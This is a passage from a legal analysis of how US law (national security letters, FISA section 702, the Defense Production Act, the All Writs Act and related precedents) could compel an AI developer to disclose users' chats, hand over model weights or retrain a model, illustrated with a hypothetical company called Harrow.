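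If a letter asked for prompts, Harrow could ask a federal court to set the request aside. Section 3511, as published by FindLaw, allows this when a request is "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". Harrow could also supply the listed records and refuse the rest. The FBI cannot punish a refusal itself. The Attorney General would have to get a court order, and Harrow would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order. The main practical risk is that a small company with no specialist lawyer hands over whatever the letter requests. The FBI made 54,935 requests by letter in 2010, so even a low error rate would affect many people.

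### How long the FBI can silence a recipient

Most national security letters come with a gag order. A senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security, interfere with an investigation, damage diplomatic relations or put someone's life or safety at risk. The company then cannot tell anyone that the FBI asked for records, except its lawyers and the people whose help it needs to comply.

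Merrill spent more than a decade fighting his gag. Judge Victor Marrero's *Decision and Order* (2015) recounts the litigation. Marrero first ruled in 2004 that the gag violated the First Amendment, and Congress revised the law while the government's appeal was pending. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit faulted the revised law for making judges accept the FBI's certification as conclusive unless they found bad faith, and for leaving recipients with the burden of going to court. The court required the government to start the case when a recipient objects, and to show a good reason to expect harm.

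Congress wrote most of this into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. A recipient that wants a court to review the gag now only has to notify the government. The government then has 30 days to apply for a court order, and the recipient must stay silent in the meantime. The judge must uphold the gag if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. If the government asks, the judge also examines its evidence without showing it to the recipient.

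The government can still lose a challenge to a gag order. Marrero found no good reason to keep the list of records in Merrill's letter secret, and Merrill was free to discuss it in late 2015. By then the letter was nearly twelve years old, and the FBI had abandoned its demand for the records nine years earlier.

Two companies, CREDO Mobile and Cloudflare, challenged the revised law in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California and therefore most of the leading AI developers. In 2017 the court agreed that the gag restricts speech because of its content and so must satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, but it held that the law passed. The companies' strongest argument was that a gag can last indefinitely, because the FBI's procedures require it to reconsider a gag only twice, three years after it opens a full investigation and when it closes the case.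 The judges thought a recipient could ask a court to review the gag again. That is a reasonable answer for a company with lawyers and a reason to speak, but many recipients have little to gain from reopening an old case.

### Foreign-intelligence orders that reach conversations

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets the government obtain the contents of communications. It created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret and usually hear only from the government. The court can issue an order against an individual target. Under section 702, which Congress added in 2008, officials choose the targets themselves within rules that the court approves each year.

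| | National security letter | Individual FISA order | Section 702 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | A senior FBI official | A judge of the surveillance court | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, under court-approved rules |
| Whose data it can seek | Anyone whose records are relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation | A foreign power or its agent, including an American agent | Foreigners whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad |
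| Prompts and replies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duration | A single request | Up to 90 days against an American, renewable | Up to a year, renewable |

To get an individual FISA order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power, such as a foreign government or terrorist group, or an agent of one. It must also show that the target uses the account or line the government wants to monitor. The U.S. Code generally limits electronic surveillance orders to 90 days, with longer periods for some foreign targets. A parallel part of FISA covers searches, including those of stored material.

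Section 702 requires much less for each target. An analyst must reasonably believe that the person is a foreigner outside the United States and expect the surveillance to yield foreign intelligence. The analyst need not suspect the target of anything, so a foreign official or an engineer at a state-owned company could qualify. Officials may not target Americans anywhere or use a foreigner as a pretext for watching an American, but they do collect messages that Americans send to a target. A targeted chatbot user might also paste an American colleague's emails into a prompt, and the agency would then receive those too.

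The government carries out this surveillance by issuing directives to companies, which must immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, keep it secret and interfere as little as possible with the target's service. FISA uses almost the same wording for individual orders, but with "technical assistance" in place of "assistance". In practice, the government sends the company identifiers such as email addresses, and the company returns those accounts' communications. The government pays the company for this work, and the company has legal protection against customer lawsuits.

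### Whether developers and data centres are covered

Section 702 directives bind "electronic communication service providers", a term that FISA defines more broadly than the Stored Communications Act does. FISA's definition includes both kinds of provider covered by that Act, and any other communication service provider with access to communications in transit or in storage. If Harrow's prompts and replies are electronic communications, which seems likely for the reasons Pfefferkorn gives, Harrow would probably fall under at least one part of the definition.

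Congress widened the definition in April 2024, after the surveillance court and its appeals court ruled in secret that an unnamed company fell outside it. The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing. The new wording covers any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Congress excluded hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities, but not data centres.

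Critics pointed out that many businesses have access to a router or a server. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in the secret case, and Senator Mark Warner promised to narrow the statute, but Congress did not narrow it that year. The department's promise gives data centres little protection if they were the reason for the change.

The wider definition matters to AI developers even if the old one already covered them, because most of them rent at least some of their machines. The government could serve a directive on the data center's operator or the cloud host and forbid it from telling the developer. If that company can reach the server but doesn't have the encryption keys, it may only be able to hand over encrypted data.

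Section 702 authorises officials to collect foreign intelligence by targeting people. Harrow's weights are not a communication to or from any of its users, so officials would need some other authority to demand them, even if Harrow is covered as a provider.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of FISA expired in June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Congress extended the law on 30 April, to 12 June. Congress then failed to agree on a longer extension. FISA lets collection continue until the surveillance court's latest yearly approval expires, which will be on 17 March 2027 according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

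Companies must therefore still obey existing directives. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that some lawmakers feared a company would use the lapse to bring a court challenge and stop supplying data in the meantime. People on all sides of the debate expected such a challenge to fail.

The law is less certain for an AI developer that had no directive before 12 June. The transitional rule preserves authorisations and directives that were already in effect, so the developer could argue that officials may not issue it a first directive under an expired law. The government would reply that its yearly authorisation remains valid and that a new directive merely carries it out. The government's argument seems slightly better, but a company could raise the objection without appearing frivolous.

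Supporters of section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other critics have wanted Congress to require a warrant for years.

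### Yahoo's challenge

A company can fight a secret directive, as Yahoo did in 2007 and 2008, but it is hard to win. The government served Yahoo with directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded section 702. Yahoo refused to comply, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it.

Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, because officials could collect the messages of Americans abroad without a warrant. Its lawyers had to argue this without seeing classified material that the government gave the court, including some of the government's procedures for choosing targets.

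In April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply. When Yahoo asked to wait for its appeal, the government sought a fine of at least $250,000 a day, which would double every week that Yahoo refused. Yahoo began supplying data that May while its appeal continued. An appeal under those conditions can't protect the users whose messages the company hands over before the ruling.

In the Yahoo appeal, the U.S. government's letter to the appeals court, *In re Directives to Yahoo Inc*, cited the email case *Warshak*. It relied on a July 2008 ruling that threw out an early challenge to warrantless email orders as premature. The court that issued that ruling decided for the email user two years later, after Yahoo had lost.

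The appeals court let Yahoo assert its customers' rights, which gave later companies a way to bring similar challenges. It then held that foreign-intelligence surveillance of targets abroad does not need a warrant if it is reasonable, and that the government's safeguards made it reasonable. The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, during the case, but the courts treated the directives as still binding. That precedent weakens any argument that the lapse of section 702 frees companies from directives issued under it.

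The public learned this over several years. The court released a redacted opinion in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo. The company's identity became public in 2013, and the government released the papers revealing the threatened fine in 2014. Until then, Yahoo's customers had no way of knowing that it had resisted.

### Why published figures come in bands

A company that has received secret intelligence orders may not publish the exact number, but the USA FREEDOM Act lets it report a range. It can report national security letters and FISA orders separately every six months in bands of 500 or 1,000, or combine them and use narrower bands. The narrowest bands are 100 wide, starting at 0–99, and apply when a company reports one combined total each year after a year's delay.

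Anthropic reports intelligence demands once a year, after a one-year delay, which fits that last option. A report of 0–99 would not show whether the company had received 99 letters about subscribers' names, a single directive covering thousands of foreign users, or no demands. OpenAI's half-yearly counts are exact, so they presumably leave out any secret intelligence orders. Google and Microsoft report bands for the whole company, so any demands about their chatbots would be counted together with those about email accounts.

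Officials argue that foreign spies could use exact figures on the orders each company receives to learn which services to avoid. If a new chatbot's count went from zero to one, its users would learn that the government had begun collecting from it. For the same reason, the law makes a company wait longer before reporting certain orders about a service that had never received one. The government also rounds some of its own figures, such as the number of Americans affected by one type of FISA monitoring, which the U.S. Code has it report in bands of 500.

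The argument against publishing exact figures is much stronger for a small or new service than for a company with hundreds of millions of users, where a spy would learn very little from the difference between 340 and 360 orders. Twitter, now X, still lost a First Amendment case seeking to publish them, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in 2023. A company that has never received an order is free to say so, and the warning systems known as warrant canaries depend on this.

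### Monitoring chats as they happen

Suppose the National Security Agency believes that an engineer in Vienna, who is not American, is using Harrow's chatbot to plan purchases of centrifuge parts for a sanctioned government. Under a section 702 directive, Harrow would have to supply his stored chats, and it could probably be made to copy each new prompt and reply as it arrived. Email companies already provide such continuing access. Harrow's engineers might need to write a little software to send the copies, but most people would call that assistance.

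The agency might next ask for an alert whenever the engineer mentions a shipping date. If Harrow already screens prompts for misuse, it would only have to add a rule for one account. If it doesn't, the demand would look more like an order to build a monitoring system. Safety monitoring therefore weakens one of a developer's best arguments against surveillance, that it lacks the means to comply.

An order to scan every user's chats for questions about centrifuges should fail under section 702. The law requires officials to target particular foreigners abroad, and most people asking about centrifuges would be students or Americans. Since 2024, it has also banned outright the deliberate collection of messages that merely mention a target. The government might argue that an automated scan collects nothing until it finds a match, but it would still be starting the scan without an identified target.

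There is a troubling precedent under a different part of FISA. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly searched all its users' incoming email for the government in 2015. The New York Times then reported that a surveillance court judge had issued an individual order, and that Yahoo had adapted its filters for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature linked to a foreign terrorist group. Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading. If the Times account is right, a judge allowed a scan of everyone's messages to find those of one group. But a signature is far more precise than a topic, so the case offers less support for scanning chats by subject.

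How much new engineering a directive can require is not publicly known. The phrase "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" is broad. The committee report behind the 1993 changes to national security letters said that companies need not create anything new, but this phrase includes no such exception. The requirement to interfere as little as possible with the service suggests a narrower reading. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit used a similar requirement in criminal wiretap law to reject an order that made a company listen to conversations through a car's emergency-call system, because the surveillance stopped the system from working for the driver.

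Copying chats would not stop Harrow's chatbot from working, so the 2003 ruling would help Harrow only a little. The ruling would help more if the agency wanted Harrow to retrain the model to draw out the engineer's plans, or to remove encryption that protected every customer. Those demands would change the service, and Harrow could argue that they went beyond assistance with collection. The surveillance court would probably decide the question in a closed hearing, perhaps after appointing an outside lawyer to argue against the government. Since 2015 officials have had to review the court's significant opinions for release, so the public might eventually read a redacted version.

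## Orders to hand over model weights

The surveillance laws that give officials access to users' conversations do not cover a model's weights. Officials can instead use a subpoena or search warrant to obtain the weights as evidence. If the US government wants to use the model, its most promising legal option is the Defense Production Act, whose main powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them.

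### Weights as evidence

American law gives weights no special protection from investigators. A grand jury, which investigates possible crimes in secret, can subpoena almost any business property that may be relevant, and a court will cancel the subpoena only if compliance would be unreasonable or oppressive. A search warrant requires probable cause, but federal rules let agents use one to seize evidence of a crime, stolen property, or anything used to commit an offence. Trade secrets are not exempt, although judges can restrict who sees them. Size is not an obstacle either, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

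If prosecutors suspected Harrow of stealing a rival's weights and selling the model as its own, Harrow's files would be the allegedly stolen property. Comparing them with the rival's weights could settle the case. Weights could also show whether a company lied to investors about having trained its own model.

The police in the arms-smuggling case have a much weaker claim. They want Harrow's model because it reads messages quickly, but its weights are not evidence of who smuggled weapons. A judge applying the ordinary rules should refuse a warrant for the weights.

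Even when weights are evidence, investigators often don't need their own copy. In the New York Times litigation, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on machines that OpenAI provided. A court could likewise have an expert compare or test weights on the developer's premises.

Investigators who get a copy of a model have no right to use it for their own work. A warrant authorises a search for evidence of a particular crime, and the company still owns the model and can ask the court to order its return. A protective order can forbid running the model for purposes outside the case, and federal officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime. But an agency with a working copy could ignore these limits, and the developer might never find out.

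### Lavabit's encryption key

The nearest precedent is a demand for encryption keys. In June 2013 a court ordered Lavabit, a small Texas email company with about 400,000 users, to help the FBI record whom one customer was communicating with. The customer was Edward Snowden, the contractor who had just leaked National Security Agency documents. Lavabit encrypted its traffic, so the FBI also demanded the private keys that protected all its customers, first with a grand jury subpoena and then with a search warrant.

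Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to extract the target's data himself for a fee. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and did not want to depend on him. Prosecutors promised that their equipment would filter out everyone else's traffic, and on 1 August Judge Claude Hilton ordered Levison to hand over the keys. Levison supplied them as an 11-page printout in type too small to read. The judge then imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. After two days, Levison gave in and closed the company.

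The court ordered Levison to surrender Lavabit's keys because the FBI needed them to collect evidence, even though the keys were not themselves evidence. The police could make the same argument about Harrow's model, but it would be weaker. Only Lavabit had the keys to its traffic, whereas officers can read seized messages themselves or use another company's model.

In April 2014 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding that Levison was in contempt. It did not decide whether the government had been entitled to the keys, because Levison had not properly raised his objections before Judge Hilton. A developer should therefore make every argument at the first hearing, even if it has only days to prepare.

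Levison could at least protect his users' future messages by shutting down. A company can also replace a key, which makes the old one useless for new traffic. But if Harrow closed, the government's copy of its weights would work as well as before.

### The French demand to X

French prosecutors have demanded access to a recommendation algorithm, which is closer to a model. In July 2025 X, Elon Musk's social network, said they had asked for access to the algorithm that decides what posts each user sees, and to real-time data on all posts. The prosecutors were investigating whether somebody had manipulated the algorithm. X called the investigation politically motivated and refused.

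The investigators would probably not have learned much from source code alone. When the company, then called Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in 2023, it withheld the weights of the models that score posts. An investigator looking for political bias would need those weights, or at least a way to run the system and compare results.

In February 2026 officers searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the European Union's police agency. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to interviews in April. By then the investigation also covered Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok. The announcement of the search did not mention the algorithm, and X may not have kept a copy in Paris. Investigators can question staff and seize computers at a local office, but they may still be unable to reach weights on servers abroad.

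### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Unlike these evidence-gathering powers, the Defense Production Act is meant to supply the government with things it wants to use. Four of its powers could affect an AI developer.

| Power | What the president can do | Past use |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Move a government order ahead of other customers' orders | Routine defence purchases, including software |
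| Compelled acceptance | Make a capable company accept and perform a contract | Ventilators from General Motors in 2020 |
| Allocation | Decide who gets materials, services or facilities, and on what conditions | Aluminium and copper in the Korean War |
| Information-gathering | Require reports and records, and inspect property | Reports on AI training under a 2023 executive order |

The power to prioritize orders is the least controversial power and the least useful for getting weights. A rated order takes priority over other customers' orders, which helps the government when supply is short. But Harrow could copy its weights for the government without delaying any other customer. A rated order would matter more for the computing power that runs the model.

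The government would therefore need to make Harrow accept a contract for a copy of the weights. Its power to do so depends largely on whether Harrow already sells such copies. Rozenshtein cites a regulation that lets a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. He also cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who notes that some agencies think they can order products a company doesn't normally make. Baker disagrees, because he thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly and did not.

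The General Motors case gives the agencies some support. In March 2020 President Trump directed officials to use the Act to make the carmaker accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a medical company and did not challenge the order, so no court ruled on it.

A developer's existing business could weaken its case against handing over weights. OpenAI installed a model on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, so it would struggle to argue that it never puts weights on government machines. It could still argue that an installation under agreed terms is a different product from a copy that the government may use as it likes. A company that offers its model only through an interface on its own servers could make the much simpler argument that it doesn't supply weights to customers.

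Courts may also apply the major questions doctrine, which makes them sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used it against President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, and the Defense Production Act is explicitly about directing industry. The doctrine would probably help Harrow more against an unusual demand for its weights than against an order to serve the Pentagon first.

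Harrow's other customers might sue if the company gave the government a model containing their confidential material. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a provision that protects companies from damages for acts "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. This gives Harrow one less reason to refuse an order, but it doesn't help the customers whose material is handed over.

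### Allocation and the lost power to requisition

Title II of the 1950 Act expressly let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials that the country urgently needed for its defence, if he could not get them on fair terms and the government paid just compensation. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, when it first renewed the Act and kept only three of the seven titles, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

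The allocation power survived, and its wording is very broad. Rozenshtein points out that the president may attach whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Officials could argue that giving the Pentagon a copy of Harrow's weights is an allocation of a material. The regulations let officials issue directives ordering a company to take or refrain from particular actions. A directive to deliver a copy of the weights would closely resemble a requisition.

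The 1950 Act is the best evidence against this reading. Congress put requisition and allocation in separate titles, which suggests that it thought they were different, and it would have had little need for Title II if allocation already let the president take property. The government could reply that requisition transfers ownership, whereas Harrow would keep its original files and be paid for a copy. That distinction is weak when the copy lets the government do everything Harrow can do with the model.

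Allocation is also meant for shortages. The Commerce Department's regulations reserve it mainly for cases where priority orders cannot secure enough supply, and weights are never in short supply once a model has been trained. Processors are often scarce, so an order that set aside part of Harrow's computing capacity for military work would be a fairly conventional allocation, and the weights would stay with Harrow. But Baker found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

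### Information about weights

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Act's information-gathering power to require frontier developers to report their training plans and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Developers also had to report who owned and possessed the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected those weights. The order did not require anyone to submit the weights. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

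Officials could plausibly use the same power to examine weights at Harrow's offices, for instance to check a security report, because the statute allows them to inspect property as well as records. Taking a copy away to run would be much harder to justify, because the power exists to help officials administer and enforce the Act. If it also let them acquire any product they could describe as information, the limits on compelled contracts would have very little effect for software.

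### The ultimatum to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that Amodei had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those limits in its contract, but in January Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts within 180 days.

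Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth most likely wanted the existing Claude model without the contractual restrictions. The argument would then be about whether Claude without those restrictions was still the same product.

The regulations give Anthropic a decent defence against a rated order. A company may reject a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and the Pentagon had already signed Anthropic's terms, which supports the claim that they were established. The defence is a little weaker because Anthropic had previously tailored some restrictions for government agencies. The Commerce Department could also override the rejection.

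The government could also use allocation, since the president may set the conditions. The case for allocation would be stronger if the Pentagon had been unable to get enough AI. But other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

If the Pentagon had won this argument, it would have gained wider use of Claude but not the weights. A demand for the weights would have raised the separate question of whether Anthropic sells copies of them at all, and an order to retrain Claude would have been even harder to defend.

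The deadline passed without a public order under the Act. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the government's victory in September. Before the deadline, Rozenshtein had pointed out that it is hard to call a company a security risk while claiming that national defence depends on its product. He also thought the legal uncertainty might help Hegseth, who only needed a threat credible enough to make Anthropic negotiate.

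### The December deadline and H.R. 7688

Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that President Trump considered the Act and existing security laws sufficient to rein in AI threats, but that experts warned nobody had tested such tools against frontier models.

Its main powers were due to expire on 30 September. A stopgap funding law moved the expiry date in the U.S. Code to 11 December 2026, when the government's funding also runs out. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48.

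As of 7 December, Congress had not agreed on what to do next. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that the Senate was preparing a large package that might include the annual defence policy bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. A week earlier, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the White House wanted funding extended to 31 March and that some Democrats preferred February. Another short extension of the Act seems most likely, since the last stopgap funding bill included one.

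The Act could still lapse. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later used the defence bill to extend it to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If it lapsed again, companies would still have to perform contracts the government had already placed under it, but the government could not use the expired provisions to impose a new contract on Harrow.

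H.R. 7688, the main proposal for a longer renewal, would extend the Act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no matching Senate bill as of August. Representative Warren Davidson, who introduced H.R. 7688, also proposed adding it to the defence bill through an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Representative Gary Palmer's rival *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would extend the Act for the same period without changing its powers.

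The Congressional Research Service says H.R. 7688 could limit the president's priority powers to addressing a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would be a modest obstacle, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in force.

The restriction may not apply to a demand for one developer's weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would add it to a subsection that limits the president's power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order to sell the Pentagon a single copy would not obviously control general distribution. A smaller edit in the same bill could help Harrow more. The president may now issue orders he considers "necessary or appropriate" for national defence, and the bill would delete "or appropriate".

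The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000 and allow officials to waive regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies". If that term covers AI models, officials could perhaps waive the rule that lets Harrow reject an order for something it doesn't sell.

### Emergency and seizure powers

If the Defense Production Act lapsed or a court read it narrowly, the government might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That act lets the president "direct and compel" certain dealings in foreign-owned property after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided four days before the Anthropic ultimatum, the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs.

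That ruling makes the 1977 Act a poor basis for taking an American company's weights. The Act applies only to property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Officials could point to Harrow's foreign investors to meet that requirement, but the Act mainly authorizes the government to freeze assets and block transactions. It permits confiscation only of foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack. It also protects trade in "informational materials", and Harrow could argue that these include weights.

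Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president take control of communications facilities in some emergencies, with compensation for their owners. For wire communication, he must first proclaim that a war or threat of war exists. A data centre that carries chatbot traffic might count as such a facility. But the section would be a weak basis for demanding the weights, because it concerns control of communications and a stored model is not a means of communication.

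The Military Selective Service Act, best known for the draft, gives the president a stronger power, which does not expire in December. The president can place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If a company refuses to fill the order, the government can take possession of the plant and run it, and those responsible for the refusal can go to prison for up to three years.

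Officials would have to show that a model is an "article", that a data centre is a plant capable of producing it, and that Congress had authorised its purchase for military use alone. A general-purpose commercial model is unlikely to meet the last condition, but a model built for the military might. Seizing the data centre could give the government possession of the machines that hold the weights. The statute would let the government run the plant to fill the order, and Harrow could object if it used the weights for anything else.

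Without a statute, the president has very little power to order a seizure. In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him that June in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black noted in the majority opinion that the Selective Service Act and Title II of the Defense Production Act allowed seizures under certain conditions, and that the government admitted it had not met them.

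Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown*, which later courts have relied on heavily, holds that presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. If a president seized weights on his own authority, opponents could object that Congress ended the general requisition power in 1953. The government could answer that Congress let the power expire but did not forbid its use. Before the 1952 seizure in *Youngstown*, by contrast, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. The objection is still strong, because *Youngstown* requires the president to find authority in a statute or the Constitution, and an expired title supplies none.

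### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the clause can protect trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on its pesticides, and the agency could disclose that research or use it to judge rivals' applications. The Court reasoned that a trade secret's value comes from keeping it from others, so disclosing it can be a taking even if the owner still has the original.

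That reasoning fits secret weights well, because they are valuable when competitors do not have them and developers spend heavily on protecting them. A developer that has published its weights would have no such claim, because they are no longer secret.

The Court found a possible taking only of data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. For later data, Monsanto knew the rules in advance and had accepted them as a condition of selling pesticides. Congress might try the same approach by requiring developers to deposit their weights before selling a model. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 ruling about raisins, would help developers resist, because the Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit. A court would then have to decide whether a frontier model is more like an ordinary product,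 such as raisins, or a dangerous one, such as pesticides.

Compensation normally reflects the owner's loss, usually measured by market value, but the weights would be hard to value because frontier developers rarely sell unrestricted copies. Harrow might lose little more than a large licence fee if an agency kept its copy secure and used it only for its own work, but it could lose most of the model's commercial value if the copy leaked. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court required payment for the customers a laundry lost when the army took over its plant, so a developer could ask for more than the cost of its computers.

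The government might not owe compensation for weights it seizes as evidence. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court refused compensation to an innocent company whose medicines expired while prosecutors held them as evidence. Harrow would have a better claim if the agency then ran the model for its own purposes, because that use would be unrelated to the prosecution.

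The right to compensation does not normally let an owner stop the government. The *Monsanto* Court refused to block disclosure because the company could sue for payment afterwards, and such cases can take years. Similarly, a copyright owner whose work the federal government uses without permission can claim money but cannot get an injunction. A developer that wants to keep its weights therefore needs to show that no law authorises the order, as the steel companies did in 1952. Those companies got their mills back after the government had seized them, but Harrow would need a ruling before it delivered the files.

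## Orders to build or retrain a model

Most legal powers over companies concern things that already exist. A subpoena can require a company to hand over documents it has, but not to write new ones. An order to make something also requires the staff's labour and judgment, and a judge then has to decide when the work is good enough. A judge can easily check whether a developer has handed over a file. But if the order is to make a model less cautious, the engineers could stop at the first version that passes a few tests, and the judge would struggle to tell whether they had really tried.

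Legislatures can impose such duties. In the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, Congress required American telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. But the Act exempted "information services", which probably include chatbots, and gave police no power to dictate a particular design. American officials who want a retrained model would have to rely on another law, most likely the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute about court orders, or the Defense Production Act. Britain and Australia have passed laws that let ministers order companies to build new means of access.

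### The All Writs Act

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" in aid of their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Courts use it to fill gaps left by other statutes. For example, a judge who has issued a warrant can use the Act to order a third party to help carry it out.

In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court explained how far a judge can go in making a company help investigators. FBI agents investigating an illegal gambling business had a court order for pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. The company told the agents which wires to use but would not lease them the spare lines they needed to install the devices unnoticed. The Court held, five to four, that the judge could make the company help.

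Later courts have drawn a test from Justice White's majority opinion, based on how close the company is to the crime, how heavy a burden the order imposes, and whether the government needs the company's help. All three factors weighed against New York Telephone. The gamblers were using its lines, and it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. It already used pen registers to check bills and catch fraud, and the order required the FBI to pay it. The agents had looked for another place to install the devices and found none. But White warned that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens.

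### The Apple cases

In October 2015 prosecutors in Brooklyn asked Magistrate Judge James Orenstein to order Apple to open the iPhone of Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case. The phone ran an old version of Apple's operating system, and Apple had extracted data from such phones for investigators many times, so prosecutors were not asking for new software. Orenstein nevertheless denied the request on 29 February 2016.

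Orenstein's main reason was that Congress had debated whether to require companies like Apple to give this kind of help and had not done so. If judges could require it anyway, the executive could get from them whatever Congress had declined to give it. Rozenshtein quotes his conclusion that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Orenstein also thought that the test that had gone against New York Telephone favored Apple. Apple had nothing to do with Feng's drug dealing, and the government had not shown that it needed Apple's help. The burdens he considered went beyond staff time and included the harm of making a company undermine security that it had promised its customers.

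The better-known case did involve new software. In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but did not know the passcode, and the phone may have been set to erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of its operating system that would switch off the erasure, accept guesses from a computer and remove the delays between them. The software would run only on Farook's phone. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks.

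Apple asked Pym to withdraw the order, and she scheduled a hearing for 22 March. The day before the hearing, the government told her that an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. A week later the FBI had the data and the government dropped the case, so no court decided whether a judge can use the All Writs Act to make a company write software. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that a contractor for one FBI unit had been close to a solution when prosecutors went to court, but poor communication inside the FBI had kept the people handling the case from learning of it. In April, somebody gave prosecutors in the Brooklyn case Feng's passcode, and that case ended before a higher judge had ruled on their appeal.

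### Removing safeguards under the All Writs Act

Suppose the police in the arms-smuggling case have a warrant for the phones. They ask a judge to order Harrow, under the Act, to train a version of its model that will profile the people in the messages. Harrow is much further removed from the crime than either earlier company was. New York Telephone's wires carried the bets and Apple had written the software that locked Farook's phone, but the smugglers may never have heard of Harrow.

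The police would also find it hard to show that they need Harrow. iPhones run only software that carries Apple's digital signature, so only Apple could supply what the FBI wanted, though the FBI turned out not to need it. Here the smugglers' phones are already open, and officers could download a model with published weights and retrain it to be less cautious.

Harrow's weakest argument would be that the order is too burdensome. Removing a refusal through further training can take fewer people and less time than Apple predicted for its software, especially if Harrow does such training for customers every week. Harrow could point to the added work of testing the new version and guarding it against theft, and cite Orenstein's view that making a company act against its own commitments is a burden in itself. A judge who counted only engineers' hours might not be persuaded.

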